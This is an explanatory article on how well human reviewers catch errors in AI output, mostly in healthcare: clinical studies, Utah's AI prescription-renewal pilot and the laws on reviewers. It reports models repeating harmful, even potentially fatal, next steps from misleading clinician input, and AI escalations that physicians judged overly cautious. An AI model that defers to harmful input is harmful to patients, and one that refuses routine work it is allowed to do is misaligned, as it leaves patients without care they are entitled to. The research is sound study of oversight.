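| Clinicians checking notes against the source document | 50% |
| Twelve radiologists looking for missing words that the rest of the text gave away | 42% to 92%, with a mean of 62% |

Only Biro and colleagues' figure, for patient messages, has a direct comparison with false statements. The catch rates were similar, but the study had only four errors, so this is weak evidence that omissions are no harder to catch. The false statements were also difficult to spot. Outdated vaccination advice reads just like current advice, so the physician has to remember the correct fact, much as with an omission. The symptoms that the drafts didn't address were in the patients' own messages, where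 the physicians could read them.

It is therefore still unclear whether people generally find omissions harder to catch than false statements. The figures suggest that omissions may be easier to catch when the reviewer can compare the text with its source or when the remaining text looks odd, but the tasks differ too much for a firm conclusion.

Even if reviewers caught omissions as reliably as other errors, most of the errors left would be omissions, because AI note-taking software makes so many of them. In three published audits, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors.

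Changing the task helped the AI reviewers more than changing the wording of their instructions. In the most sensitive version, the model first listed the facts in the consultation transcript, then looked for each one in the note. It flagged 37% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones. At a similar false alarm rate, the best of the eight ordinary versions flagged only 8% of the notes with an omission.

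A human reviewer could work the same way, by listing what a reply must contain before reading the draft. Expertise would then matter a great deal, because a specialist can write a better list. But the evidence for the improvement comes from tests on language models, and the method requires access to the source. A doctor who sees only the patient's message can't list the drugs in the patient's medical record.

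### Too little time

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described an extreme case of hurried review at Cigna, a large US health insurer. For some claims, software compared each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considered it acceptable. If the patient's diagnosis wasn't on the list, the claim went to a company doctor, who signed the denial. The software was more than a decade old and did only simple matching, but the doctor had the same role as someone reviewing an AI's output.

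According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that the doctors signed the denials in batches without seeing patients' records. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took about ten seconds.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them, and said the system was meant to pay for certain routine screenings faster. It also said the reviews happened after treatment, so they never prevented anyone from getting care. When two members sued over the system, Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable", as The Hospitalist reported.

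The reporting does not show how many of the denials were wrong, but it describes one that was. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a patient's vitamin D test, although the test had confirmed the deficiency his doctor suspected. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the decision because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent doctor then reviewed the record and found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid. The second Cigna doctor's letter cites the patient's records, so access to them was evidently not enough by itself to prevent the error.

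Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal such denials, so the doctors who signed them would never hear about most of their mistakes. According to ProPublica, they did receive a monthly scorecard showing how many cases they had cleared.

Lijo's search model shows why even an excellent doctor could catch very few errors at that speed. The table lists how many errors each of the same two hypothetical reviewers would catch in a given time. As before, they take 5 and 15 minutes on average to find an error.

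| Time per case | Faster reviewer catches | Slower reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 1 minute | 18% | 6% |
| 4.5 minutes | 59% | 26% |
| 12.5 minutes | 92% | 57% |

With 1.2 seconds per case, the faster reviewer is three times as good as the slower one but still misses almost every error. That advantage becomes useful only when reviewers have several minutes. In one of the simulations that *For the record* covers, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a drafted note. Specialists who get only seconds per case can't use the skill their employer is paying for.

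Reviewers can miss errors even when they have more time, as the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' first trial did with 12.5 minutes per case. The model also depends on reviewers using their time to search for errors, which confirmation bias can prevent, as it seems to have done with Recchia and colleagues' freelancers.

### Noticing an error without correcting it

Reviewers who suspect an error don't always correct it. Some don't know the right answer, which lowers the repair rate. Others have reasons to go along with the AI, such as the legal worries of two radiologists in the brain scan study.

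*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured separately whether people noticed an AI's errors and whether they changed their own scores. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's score and reasoning for each quality, said how far they agreed, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with seeded errors at least two points away from the original on a five-point scale. The analysis used 26 of these errors.

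The raters disagreed with the seeded errors 44% of the time and with correct AI scores 10% of the time. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. But they revised their own scores only 21% of the time after seeing a seeded error, and 17% after a correct AI score. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their ratings.

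Raters were often right to leave a rating unchanged. They had recorded their own scores before they saw the AI's, so they could reject a seeded error by doing nothing. Of the scores they revised after seeing a seeded error, only 17% moved towards it, or roughly 11 of the 312 ratings overall.

The raters' reluctance to change their own answers protected them from the AI's errors. A doctor reviewing an AI-drafted message starts from the AI's answer instead, so the same reluctance would let those errors through to the patient. A catch rate of 44% could therefore leave very different numbers of errors, depending on whether the default is the reviewer's answer or the AI's.

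The raters' reluctance could also be harmful when the AI was right. In a video on meiosis, a form of cell division, the AI pointed out that the narrator had placed DNA replication in the wrong phase. All 12 raters had accepted the explanation, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The raters were experienced in teaching but not necessarily in biology. Lack of subject knowledge probably explains few of the missed seeded errors, though, because the researchers excluded errors that a rater could not verify from the video.

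### Losing the skill

Reviewers may also become less able to catch errors over time. A doctor who relies on software to mark suspicious spots gets less practice at searching for them, but still needs that skill when the software misses one.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, published in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology. Four centres in Poland had introduced AI that highlights possible polyps on the screen during colonoscopies, and doctors then did some examinations with it and some without. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 unaided ones from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later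 ones.

The doctors were experienced, so they had already learned to search. But the study was observational and had no comparison centres without AI, so other changes around the same time could have contributed. One possibility is workload, since the centres did far more colonoscopies in total after they introduced AI.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may have got used to waiting for the highlights and looked less carefully without them. If so, they might recover quickly with regular unaided sessions, whereas a real loss of skill would require retraining. The study's results are consistent with both explanations.

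The main danger for a reviewer is the polyps that the AI misses. The study measured how well doctors worked with the AI switched off, not how many of the AI's misses they caught with it on. A hospital that wants to know whether its reviewers are getting worse would have to test them directly, because their licences and years of experience would not show a decline.

### Conditions in which competence helps

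Reviewers do sometimes catch a faulty system. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the system to show some wrong scores. The researchers worked out the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions.

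The screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's history in the county's records, so a score that didn't fit this evidence would have looked suspicious.

This is better evidence about real work than most of the experiments because the decisions affected actual families. However, the researchers counted a score as wrong only if it differed from the one the system should have produced, which leaves out correctly calculated scores that misjudge a family. A bare number may also be easier to doubt than a language model's fluent explanation, which gives the reviewer reasons to believe its conclusion.

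Human review also worked well on notes produced by speech recognition. According to *For the record*, it reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers who were present at the consultation have an advantage because they know what the notes should contain.

Independent information seems to be the most important condition. Without it, even a specialist can only judge whether an output is plausible, and wrong outputs are often plausible. The reviewer also needs enough time to use the information and the authority to overrule the system. The screeners had both to some degree. Feedback on past decisions should also help, provided it includes cases where the reviewer disagreed with the AI. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments received feedback after every patient, but their own choices made it misleading.

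Having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's probably also helps. The raters in *EduPanel* did this, and few moved towards the seeded errors. However, no comparable group saw the AI's scores first, so the study doesn't show how much the order contributed.

Working in this order also uses up much of the time the AI is meant to save. Once a doctor has thought through a patient's message, a draft saves little more than some typing. A clinic could require this order only for messages that look serious, but someone would have to sort them first, and most of the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study did not recognise the child with ketoacidosis as an emergency.

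## What a qualified reviewer adds when the AI is more accurate

A reviewer with independent information, enough time and the authority to overrule the AI can act on their own judgement, but this helps only if that judgement improves on the AI's. Suppose an AI is right more often than the specialist who checks it. When they disagree and one of them is right, it will usually be the AI. A conscientious specialist who overrules the AI at every disagreement then makes the decisions worse overall, and the hospital also pays for their time.

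### How far ahead the AI can be

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its AI system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the AI was right on 83% of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, while the physicians, who could use reference materials, were right on 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

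By the break-even formula, a reviewer of an AI that is right 83% of the time has to correct its wrong answers at nearly five times the rate at which they spoil its right ones. A reviewer who changes 10% of the right answers to wrong ones would have to correct about half of the wrong answers to break even. Doctors who solve only 36% of such cases themselves are unlikely to manage that by trusting their own diagnosis.

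The Microsoft study does not show that the AI is more accurate than the person who would review its answers. The physicians in the study were generalists, whereas a hospital could send a difficult heart case to a cardiologist. The physicians also worked separately from the AI, so the study did not test how well they could review its answers.

Simulated cases also leave out much of a doctor's work. Someone has already examined the patient, noticed a rash and decided to record it. A real patient may forget a symptom, refuse a test or get worse while waiting for the result. Journals also choose unusual cases to publish, though the AI's 33-point lead on the emergency cases suggests that this explains only part of the gap. These limits are good reasons to doubt that the exact figures would hold in a clinic, but weaker reasons to expect doctors to overtake the AI when both work from the same written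 information.

### Doctor and AI together

Trials can compare doctors who use AI with doctors working alone, which shows whether a hospital should buy the AI. To find out whether the doctor adds anything, trials have to compare doctors who use AI with the AI working alone, and the results of that comparison are much less favorable to doctors.

*AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) summarises three randomised trials. In the first, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave some doctors GPT-4, a now very old model, and others only conventional resources. The doctors with GPT-4 were not significantly better at diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. Its advice was apparently good, but the doctors made little use of it. In a second trial, on treatment decisions, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it, but they took longer and did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone.

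The third trial, by Everett and colleagues (2026), tested having the AI give either the first opinion or the second. Both arrangements improved on conventional resources, but again working together did not clearly beat the AI alone. A 2026 meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues also found that clinicians with a language model did better on average than clinicians without one on several measures of diagnosis, though Bokov and colleagues warn of substantial publication bias in this research. According to Amoei and colleagues, the meta-analysis found that teams did not reliably outperform whichever of the two, human or model, was better alone.

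These trials don't prove that the doctor adds nothing, and some may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. But anyone who claims that a doctor makes an accurate AI more accurate still needs evidence.

Part of the explanation may be that the two opinions are no longer independent. In a later analysis of 58 cases from Everett and colleagues' trial, the model's answer contained every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of cases when the model answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. The 3% shows roughly how often this would happen without any influence. A doctor who shares their diagnoses and then finds them all in the AI's answer may feel reassured, but most of that agreement comes from the doctor's own list.

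*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) studied this effect with 61 NEJM cases and eight models in 21 configurations. Each model first diagnosed a case from the description alone. It then saw the same description with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, and was told to do its own analysis anyway. The model's list included at least three of the expert clinician's diagnoses in 66% of runs without the clinician's list and 94% with it.

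Whether a clinician's list of diagnoses helped the models depended on the clinician. With an expert's list, the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Some of that gain came from copying, because the expert's list always contained the correct diagnosis. When the list omitted the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often. The rate fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o, the oldest model that Lopez and colleagues single out, but barely fell for Gemini 3 Pro.

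The misleading lists also contained harmful next steps, which clinicians had graded by severity. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that could lead to death, the worst grade, and Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting repeated 11%. When Lopez and colleagues told three models that the clinician was unsure, the models recovered the lost accuracy and kept the benefit of good input.

A clinician's competence can therefore affect the result before there is an answer to review. An expert who types their reasoning into the AI may improve its answer, and a poorly qualified user may make it worse. Newer models seem harder to mislead, so both effects may be shrinking. Either way, a doctor who wants an independent second opinion should get the AI's answer before telling it what they think.

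### Pooling separate judgements

In a study of written cases by Zöller and colleagues, groups that mixed physicians and language models diagnosed more accurately than individual physicians, individual models, groups of only physicians or groups of only models. The physicians and the models made different errors, so each could make up for some of the other's mistakes. Amoei and colleagues point out that humans and models differed from each other more than the models differed among themselves. A hospital that wants a second opinion on an AI's diagnosis may therefore gain more from a doctor than from another AI, even if the doctor is less accurate.

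However, the physicians and models in those mixed groups worked separately, and the researchers combined their diagnoses afterwards. In ordinary review, by contrast, one person sees the AI's answer and makes the final decision.

In an invented example, an AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly 85% of the time, each doctor is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. A doctor who sees the AI's answer first adopts it in half the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed.

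| Who decides | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 85.0% |
| One doctor, who sees the AI's answer first | 80.0% |
| Majority of the AI and two doctors, all judging separately | 88.1% |
| The same majority, but the doctors see the AI's answer first | 85.8% |

The single reviewer makes the AI's decisions worse, but two doctors of the same ability improve them when they judge separately and their answers are pooled with the AI's. The pool overturns a right answer from the AI only if both doctors make the same mistake. This happens to about 6% of the AI's right answers, compared with 12.5% for the single reviewer. The pool also corrects 56% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 37.5%. Most of this advantage disappears if the doctors see the AI's answer before they decide.

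However, pooling also stops helping once the AI is accurate enough. With doctors of this ability, a single reviewer helps only if the AI is right less than 75% of the time, and the pool helps only if the AI is right less than 90% of the time. Above 90%, when two doctors outvote the AI, the AI is more likely to be right. Giving the AI more votes would prevent this harm, but the doctors would then never change the outcome. Doctors would help even less if they tended to make the same errors as the AI, and the physicians in Zöller and colleagues' study did worse than usual on the cases that a model had missed. The models in that study are also long out of date, so it does not show that physicians would still improve a group of today's models.

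Pooling also takes more of doctors' time, since every case in the example needs two doctors. Amoei and colleagues suggest a less demanding version in which one clinician records a diagnosis before seeing the model's, and the hospital sends the case to a second, uninvolved clinician only if the two diagnoses disagree. Cases where the first clinician and the model agree on a wrong diagnosis therefore get no second review.

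### Sending only some cases to the specialist

If a specialist improves some of the AI's decisions and makes others worse, a hospital could use selective review, asking the specialist to check only the decisions where review is likely to help.

Suppose an AI is confident in 800 of 1,000 cases and unsure in the other 200. It gets 16 of the confident cases and 80 of the unsure ones wrong, or 96 in total. In the cases they review, a specialist corrects 60% of the AI's errors and changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones. If they review everything, about 84 decisions are still wrong, because in the confident cases they fix about 10 errors and create about 39. If they review only the 200 unsure cases, 54 decisions are wrong, and they review a fifth as many cases.

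Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) developed an early method for teaching an AI system when to leave a diagnosis to a clinician, so that the two together would be more accurate. Choosing well requires knowing about the clinician as well as the AI, because sending a specialist a case the AI is unsure about is worthwhile only if the specialist is likely to do better. The specialist may not do better, since some cases are hard for everyone.

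Jain and colleagues later tested a similar idea outside medicine, in fact-checking. Lay raters improved the results when they judged only the sentences on which the AI was least confident. There is less evidence from clinics. Amoei and colleagues propose that reviewers concentrate on cases with warning signs, such as an unusual presentation or a model that gives different answers to the same question. They say the natural next study is a direct comparison with reviewing every case.

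Selective review misses the errors the AI makes confidently. In the example, these are 16 of the 54 wrong decisions, and they could be the most dangerous. A hospital can estimate how many errors it is missing by checking a random sample of the confident cases, but a small sample will rarely include a rare error.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing with real patients a gradual move from full review to selective review. A 2024 law lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy temporarily waive rules for companies testing AI services. In October 2025 the office signed an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company whose AI renews prescriptions, and the service was open to patients by January 2026. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

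The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes how an AI renews prescriptions. Patients prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or an old label. The AI then checks their prescription records in Surescripts and asks whether the medicine is working, what else they take, and whether they have new side effects, allergies or illnesses. It can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or pass the request to a doctor. About 190 common drugs are eligible for renewal, but the AI can't renew a controlled substance, start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

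Physician review becomes lighter in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

*AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes the 250 as prescriptions in each class of medication, but under the agreement they are patients in total. The article also mentions that Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance for the system.

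A trial of 250 patients is small for detecting rare but serious mistakes. Even if each patient made one request in phase one and no renewal was dangerous, the state could be 95% confident only that the true rate of dangerous renewals was below about 1.2%. Monthly sampling in phase three would also be a weak check. If ten renewals in a month were dangerous, a 5% sample would miss all of them about 60% of the time, and a 10% sample about 35% of the time.

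On 20 April 2026, before the pilot had produced many results, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend it immediately, and complained that it had heard of the agreement only after the system went live. The board argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because someone has to check for side effects and new interactions and consider whether the dose is still right. Patients who keep renewing without these checks may stay on an outdated treatment for years.

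The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch. It also argues that, because a licensed physician reviews every decision in phase one, the programme is "already operating safely at the standard of care". This is a strong claim about what qualified reviewers add, but the letter gives no figures on how many errors those physicians catch.

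TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The AI proposed a renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of these proposals. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a physician. The physicians agreed with 69% of these escalations and considered the rest too cautious.

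For every 1,000 requests, these percentages work out roughly as follows.

| | Physician would renew | Physician wants more first |
|---|---|---|
| AI proposes renewal | 655 | 65 |
| AI escalates | 87 | 193 |

The right-hand column contains 258 requests that the physicians thought needed something more. The AI escalated about three quarters of them. In phase three, the rest would go straight to the pharmacy, and a physician would later look at perhaps one in ten or twenty.

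The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, wrote to the board in June that agreement rates alone do not establish that the AI is safe to use independently. It also argued that physicians who review the AI's proposals may trust them too much. The College opposes autonomous renewals until there is independent evidence that they are safe, including evidence on what the AI misses.

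The state's own reports are cautiously positive. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, after about three months nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the office, and Doctronic had rated the risk in every reported disagreement as no higher than minor to moderate. But outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found potential weaknesses, and the office did not yet have good evidence of benefits.

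Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* described five-month results from the pilot, which was then still in phase one. The results came from a small sample and from Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since started an independent evaluation. The 12-month agreement expired in late October 2026 unless the state granted the single extension its terms allow.

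Utah is expanding the approach. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more pilots that the state announced in October. AI will plan pelvic floor exercises, renew prescriptions and prescribe acne treatment, and clinicians will review its work in phases. Stevens's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026) reports that the state also announced a network of outside evaluators.

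### Why agreement is not accuracy

When an agreement rate is 91%, accuracy can be higher or lower than 91%. If an AI and a doctor are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, they could agree on anything from 80% to 100% of them. At 100%, they make exactly the same mistakes, so comparing their answers reveals none of them.

The agreement rate also depends on how often physicians would renew. Based on the Utah figures, they would have renewed about 742 of every 1,000 requests, so a program that proposed renewal for everyone would have agreed with them 74% of the time. The AI's 91% is clearly better than that, though by less than it may seem.

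Doctors also disagree with each other, which limits how often they can agree with the AI. Human Progress quotes a comment on the same results saying that at least one of two physicians agreed with 97% of the proposed renewals. If the 91% is an average over both physicians' reviews, then both agreed with about 85% of the proposals, only one agreed with 12%, and neither agreed with 3%. The two physicians would then have agreed with each other in about 88% of cases. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, similarly reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other. Some of the 9% may therefore be cases where the AI was right and one doctor was unusually cautious.

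The more serious problem is that the reviewing physicians judged each renewal from information the AI had gathered. Suppose a hospital took a patient off a drug last week, the dispensing record still lists it, and the patient forgets to mention the change. The AI proposes a renewal, and a physician who reads its notes sees nothing wrong and agrees. The state counts this as a success. Medical training would help the physician here only if it prompted them to look for the hospital's records.

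To measure the accuracy of the AI and the physicians, the state would need a standard to compare both with. A clinician could decide a sample of cases using the full medical record, without seeing the AI's proposals, or researchers could track patients' outcomes. Deliberately adding errors to the AI's proposals would show how many bad proposals the reviewers catch. For phase one, the agreement measures the AI's approval rate, its agreement with physicians and whether prescriptions reach the pharmacy, but sets no pass mark for any of them.

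### What competence may still supply

A less accurate reviewer can still improve on an AI if the reviewer has information that the AI lacks. In a memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) lists facts that a full medical record may contain and a dispensing record does not: recent blood tests, blood pressure, a new pregnancy, a diagnosis that the patient would rather not mention, or a note that another doctor has stopped the drug. The Office concedes that such facts matter most for long-term illnesses, which are what the pilot covers.

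The memo nevertheless recommends against requiring access to the record. It argues that ordinary care often works without the record too, since busy practices approve renewals with little individual review and pharmacists in most states can give emergency refills from the dispensing history alone. More than a fifth of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a strict rule could shut many of them out. The office prefers that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and note the reason if they refuse. It also argues that the list already leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the same memo proposes requiring recent laboratory results for chlorthalidone and some blood thinners, which are on the list, and removing the heart drug flecainide from the list.

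A doctor who knows facts about the patient that the AI lacks can catch errors the AI would miss, even if the AI is much better at diagnosis. This advantage comes as much from access to information as from skill, and it would shrink if the AI could read the same record. The skill is in realising which fact is missing. A specialist who sees a request for a blood thinner knows to ask about kidney function, while a lay reviewer might not check it even with the whole record open.

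The AI's lead over doctors in the Microsoft study was larger on very hard cases than on typical ones, and the AI in the Beijing experiment also did better than the doctors on rare diseases. For rare diseases, these results contradict the claim, often made by defenders of human review, that people are better at recognising unusual cases. People may still have an advantage when the situation is unusual in a way the system's designers did not foresee. For example, if someone answers the questions on behalf of a confused spouse, an experienced clinician might notice that the answers don't sound like the patient. This seems plausible, but none of the trials of doctors and AI working together tested it.

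Some decisions have no single right answer, so the AI can't be more accurate about them. Bokov and colleagues cite research in which second opinions between doctors sometimes changed the treatment more often than the diagnosis, and it was not always possible to say whose opinion was more accurate. For example, an 88-year-old woman who takes apixaban, a blood thinner on Utah's list, may have started to fall. Continuing the drug lowers her risk of a stroke, and stopping it lowers her risk of a dangerous bleed. A specialist, and perhaps a good AI, can explain and estimate both risks, but the choice depends partly on which outcome she fears more. A physician who reviews her renewal from the AI's notes would have to call and ask her.

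## How the law treats a qualified reviewer

If the physician approves that renewal without calling the woman, and she falls and bleeds, a court may have to decide whether a competent doctor would have called first. Other laws apply long before any lawsuit. Some require a qualified person to make or check a decision, while others relax the rules for an AI tool or message if a qualified person reviews it. These laws differ widely in who counts as qualified.

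### Rules that require a competent reviewer

The broadest rules are in the EU's AI Act, which regulates "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants, score borrowers or form part of a medical device. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires the company that builds the system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it, stop it and stay aware of automation bias. *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

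An expert who isn't allowed to overrule the system would therefore not meet the requirement. But each organisation has to decide how much competence is necessary, and neither article sets a minimum time for review. "Support" might include enough time, though a regulator or court would have to decide that. Awareness of automation bias is a modest aim, since even the AI-trained physicians in Qazi and colleagues' first trial did worse when some recommendations were wrong.

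The Act is strictest about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person catches 70% of false matches and their errors are independent, together they catch 91%. They catch fewer if the same lookalikes fool both of them.

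None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists medical devices among these products.

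The amendment also weakened a separate duty on AI literacy. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), organisations previously had to ensure that their staff were AI-literate, and now have to take measures to support the development of that literacy. Lawmakers made the change because they considered the stricter duty a burden on smaller businesses in particular.

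US rules are narrower but often more specific about the reviewer. California's SB 1120 concerns health insurers that use AI to decide whether care is medically necessary. Under the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis, only a licensed physician, or another provider competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues, may deny, delay or modify care. The law took effect on 1 January 2025, according to Cohen Healthcare Law's *California’s “Physicians Make Decisions Act” Regulates the Use of AI*.

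Under the final statute, the reviewer must also consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history. A doctor who signed denials in batches without opening the records, as former Cigna employees described, would not comply. The rule covers only decisions that go against the patient, so an insurer can still let software approve care by itself. That limit makes sense if the main danger is wrongful denial, but it leaves patients unprotected from harmful treatments that the software approves.

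Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run for older and disabled Americans, face a similar federal rule. Before a plan refuses care as medically unnecessary, a physician or other health professional with expertise in the relevant field must review the request. The reviewer doesn't need to have the same specialty as the treating doctor. In 2024 guidance, the federal agency that runs Medicare said that plans may use algorithms to help make these decisions but must base each decision on the individual patient's circumstances.

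Illinois went further in August 2025 with a law on AI in therapy. A licensed professional may use AI to draft a treatment plan but must review and approve it. AI may not hold therapeutic conversations with clients, even if a therapist supervises, and each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. A therapist who reads a transcript afterwards can't stop a harmful reply from reaching the client, and the ban on conversations avoids this problem.

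### Rules that change the status of a tool or message

Software that helps to diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device under US law, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it. Congress exempted some software in 2016, partly because a health professional stands between it and the patient. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, sets out four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

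1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

Under the first condition, an AI tool that reads chest X-rays is a device no matter how expert the radiologist who checks every result. Software that summarises a radiologist's written findings, however, can avoid FDA oversight.

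The FDA defines "health professional" broadly, as anyone a state or other governing body has licensed, registered or certified to provide health care. Dentists, physical therapists and licensed practical nurses qualify. The agency recommends that developers name the intended user, but its definition doesn't require competence in the subject of the software's recommendations. According to the FDA guidance, software that gives the same advice directly to patients is a device, although the agency doesn't enforce device requirements against every such product.

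The guidance unusually treats time as a condition of review. Software for urgent decisions can't qualify for the exemption, because a professional is unlikely to have time to examine the basis for its advice. For example, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from blood pressure, smoking history and similar facts, but those rules apply in full if the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The agency reasons that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly.

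The fourth condition concerns what the software is meant to make possible, so a clinic that gives its doctors ten seconds for each recommendation does not turn exempt software into a device. The FDA recommends that developers describe the data and methods behind the software, show how the software applied them to the patient, and flag missing information. It also says some developers may need to run usability tests.

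This information could help a reviewer, but it could also make a wrong recommendation more convincing, as the AI's reasoning and verdict did for the lay raters in Jain and colleagues' study. Specialists might react differently, but it would still be useful to test whether the explanations used to qualify for an exemption help professionals reject bad advice.

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when a clinic uses generative AI to write to patients about their health. The clinic must tell patients that AI wrote the message and how to reach a human, unless a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message.

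Some physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation sent faulty drafts unedited. In California, patients could receive the same mistakes without a disclaimer if a physician had read the drafts first. It isn't clear how much a disclaimer would help, since lay readers are poor at spotting wrong medical answers, but it might prompt some patients to ask a question.

### Licences, time and measured performance

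The table compares what these rules require of the reviewer and the review.

| Rule | Licence | Knowledge of the subject | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (from 2027 and 2028) | Not required | "Necessary competence" | Limits of the system | No minimum |
| California SB 1120 | Required | Specific clinical issues | Patient's history | No minimum |
| Medicare Advantage | Required | Relevant field | Patient's circumstances | No minimum |
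| Illinois therapy law | Required | Implied by the licence | Not specified | No minimum |
| FDA exemption | Licence, registration or certificate | Not specified | Basis of the recommendation | Urgent decisions excluded |
| California AB 3030 | Licence or certificate | Not specified | Not specified | No minimum |

None of them requires anyone to measure how many errors the reviewer catches. Time limits in health insurance often make careful review harder. Since January 2026, Medicare Advantage plans have had to answer most standard requests for prior approval within seven days. This protects patients from long waits, but a plan with too few reviewers can meet the deadline by giving each request less attention.

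US law already regulates the workload and performance of some people who read medical samples, so similar rules are possible for people who review AI output. Federal laboratory rules limit a person who screens cervical smears under a microscope to 100 slides in 24 hours and require a yearly test on slides with known diagnoses. A similar test for reviewers of AI output could use deliberately planted errors, updated for each new model.

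### How liability reaches the reviewer

A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice generally has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused an injury. Reviewer competence matters mainly for proving breach, because the court compares the doctor's conduct with a standard.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) describes two versions of the standard of care for doctors in the United States. Traditionally, courts judged doctors by professional custom, meaning the skill and knowledge that other doctors normally have. Some states now ask what a reasonable physician would have done. Courts generally compare specialists with other specialists, so a radiologist may be liable for missing a nodule that an emergency doctor could miss without blame.

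A custom-based standard and a reasonable-physician standard could lead to different outcomes when a doctor misses an error in an AI draft. Each error in Biro and colleagues' simulation got past most of the physicians. A doctor who missed a similar error in practice could argue that most colleagues would have missed it too, which is a good defence if custom sets the standard. A jury applying the reasonable-physician standard could instead decide that most doctors are careless when they review drafts.

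The patient might also sue the developer. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, which applies in most US states, the maker of a prescription drug or medical device can meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. The idea is that the doctor understands the warning, knows the patient and uses that knowledge to decide on treatment.

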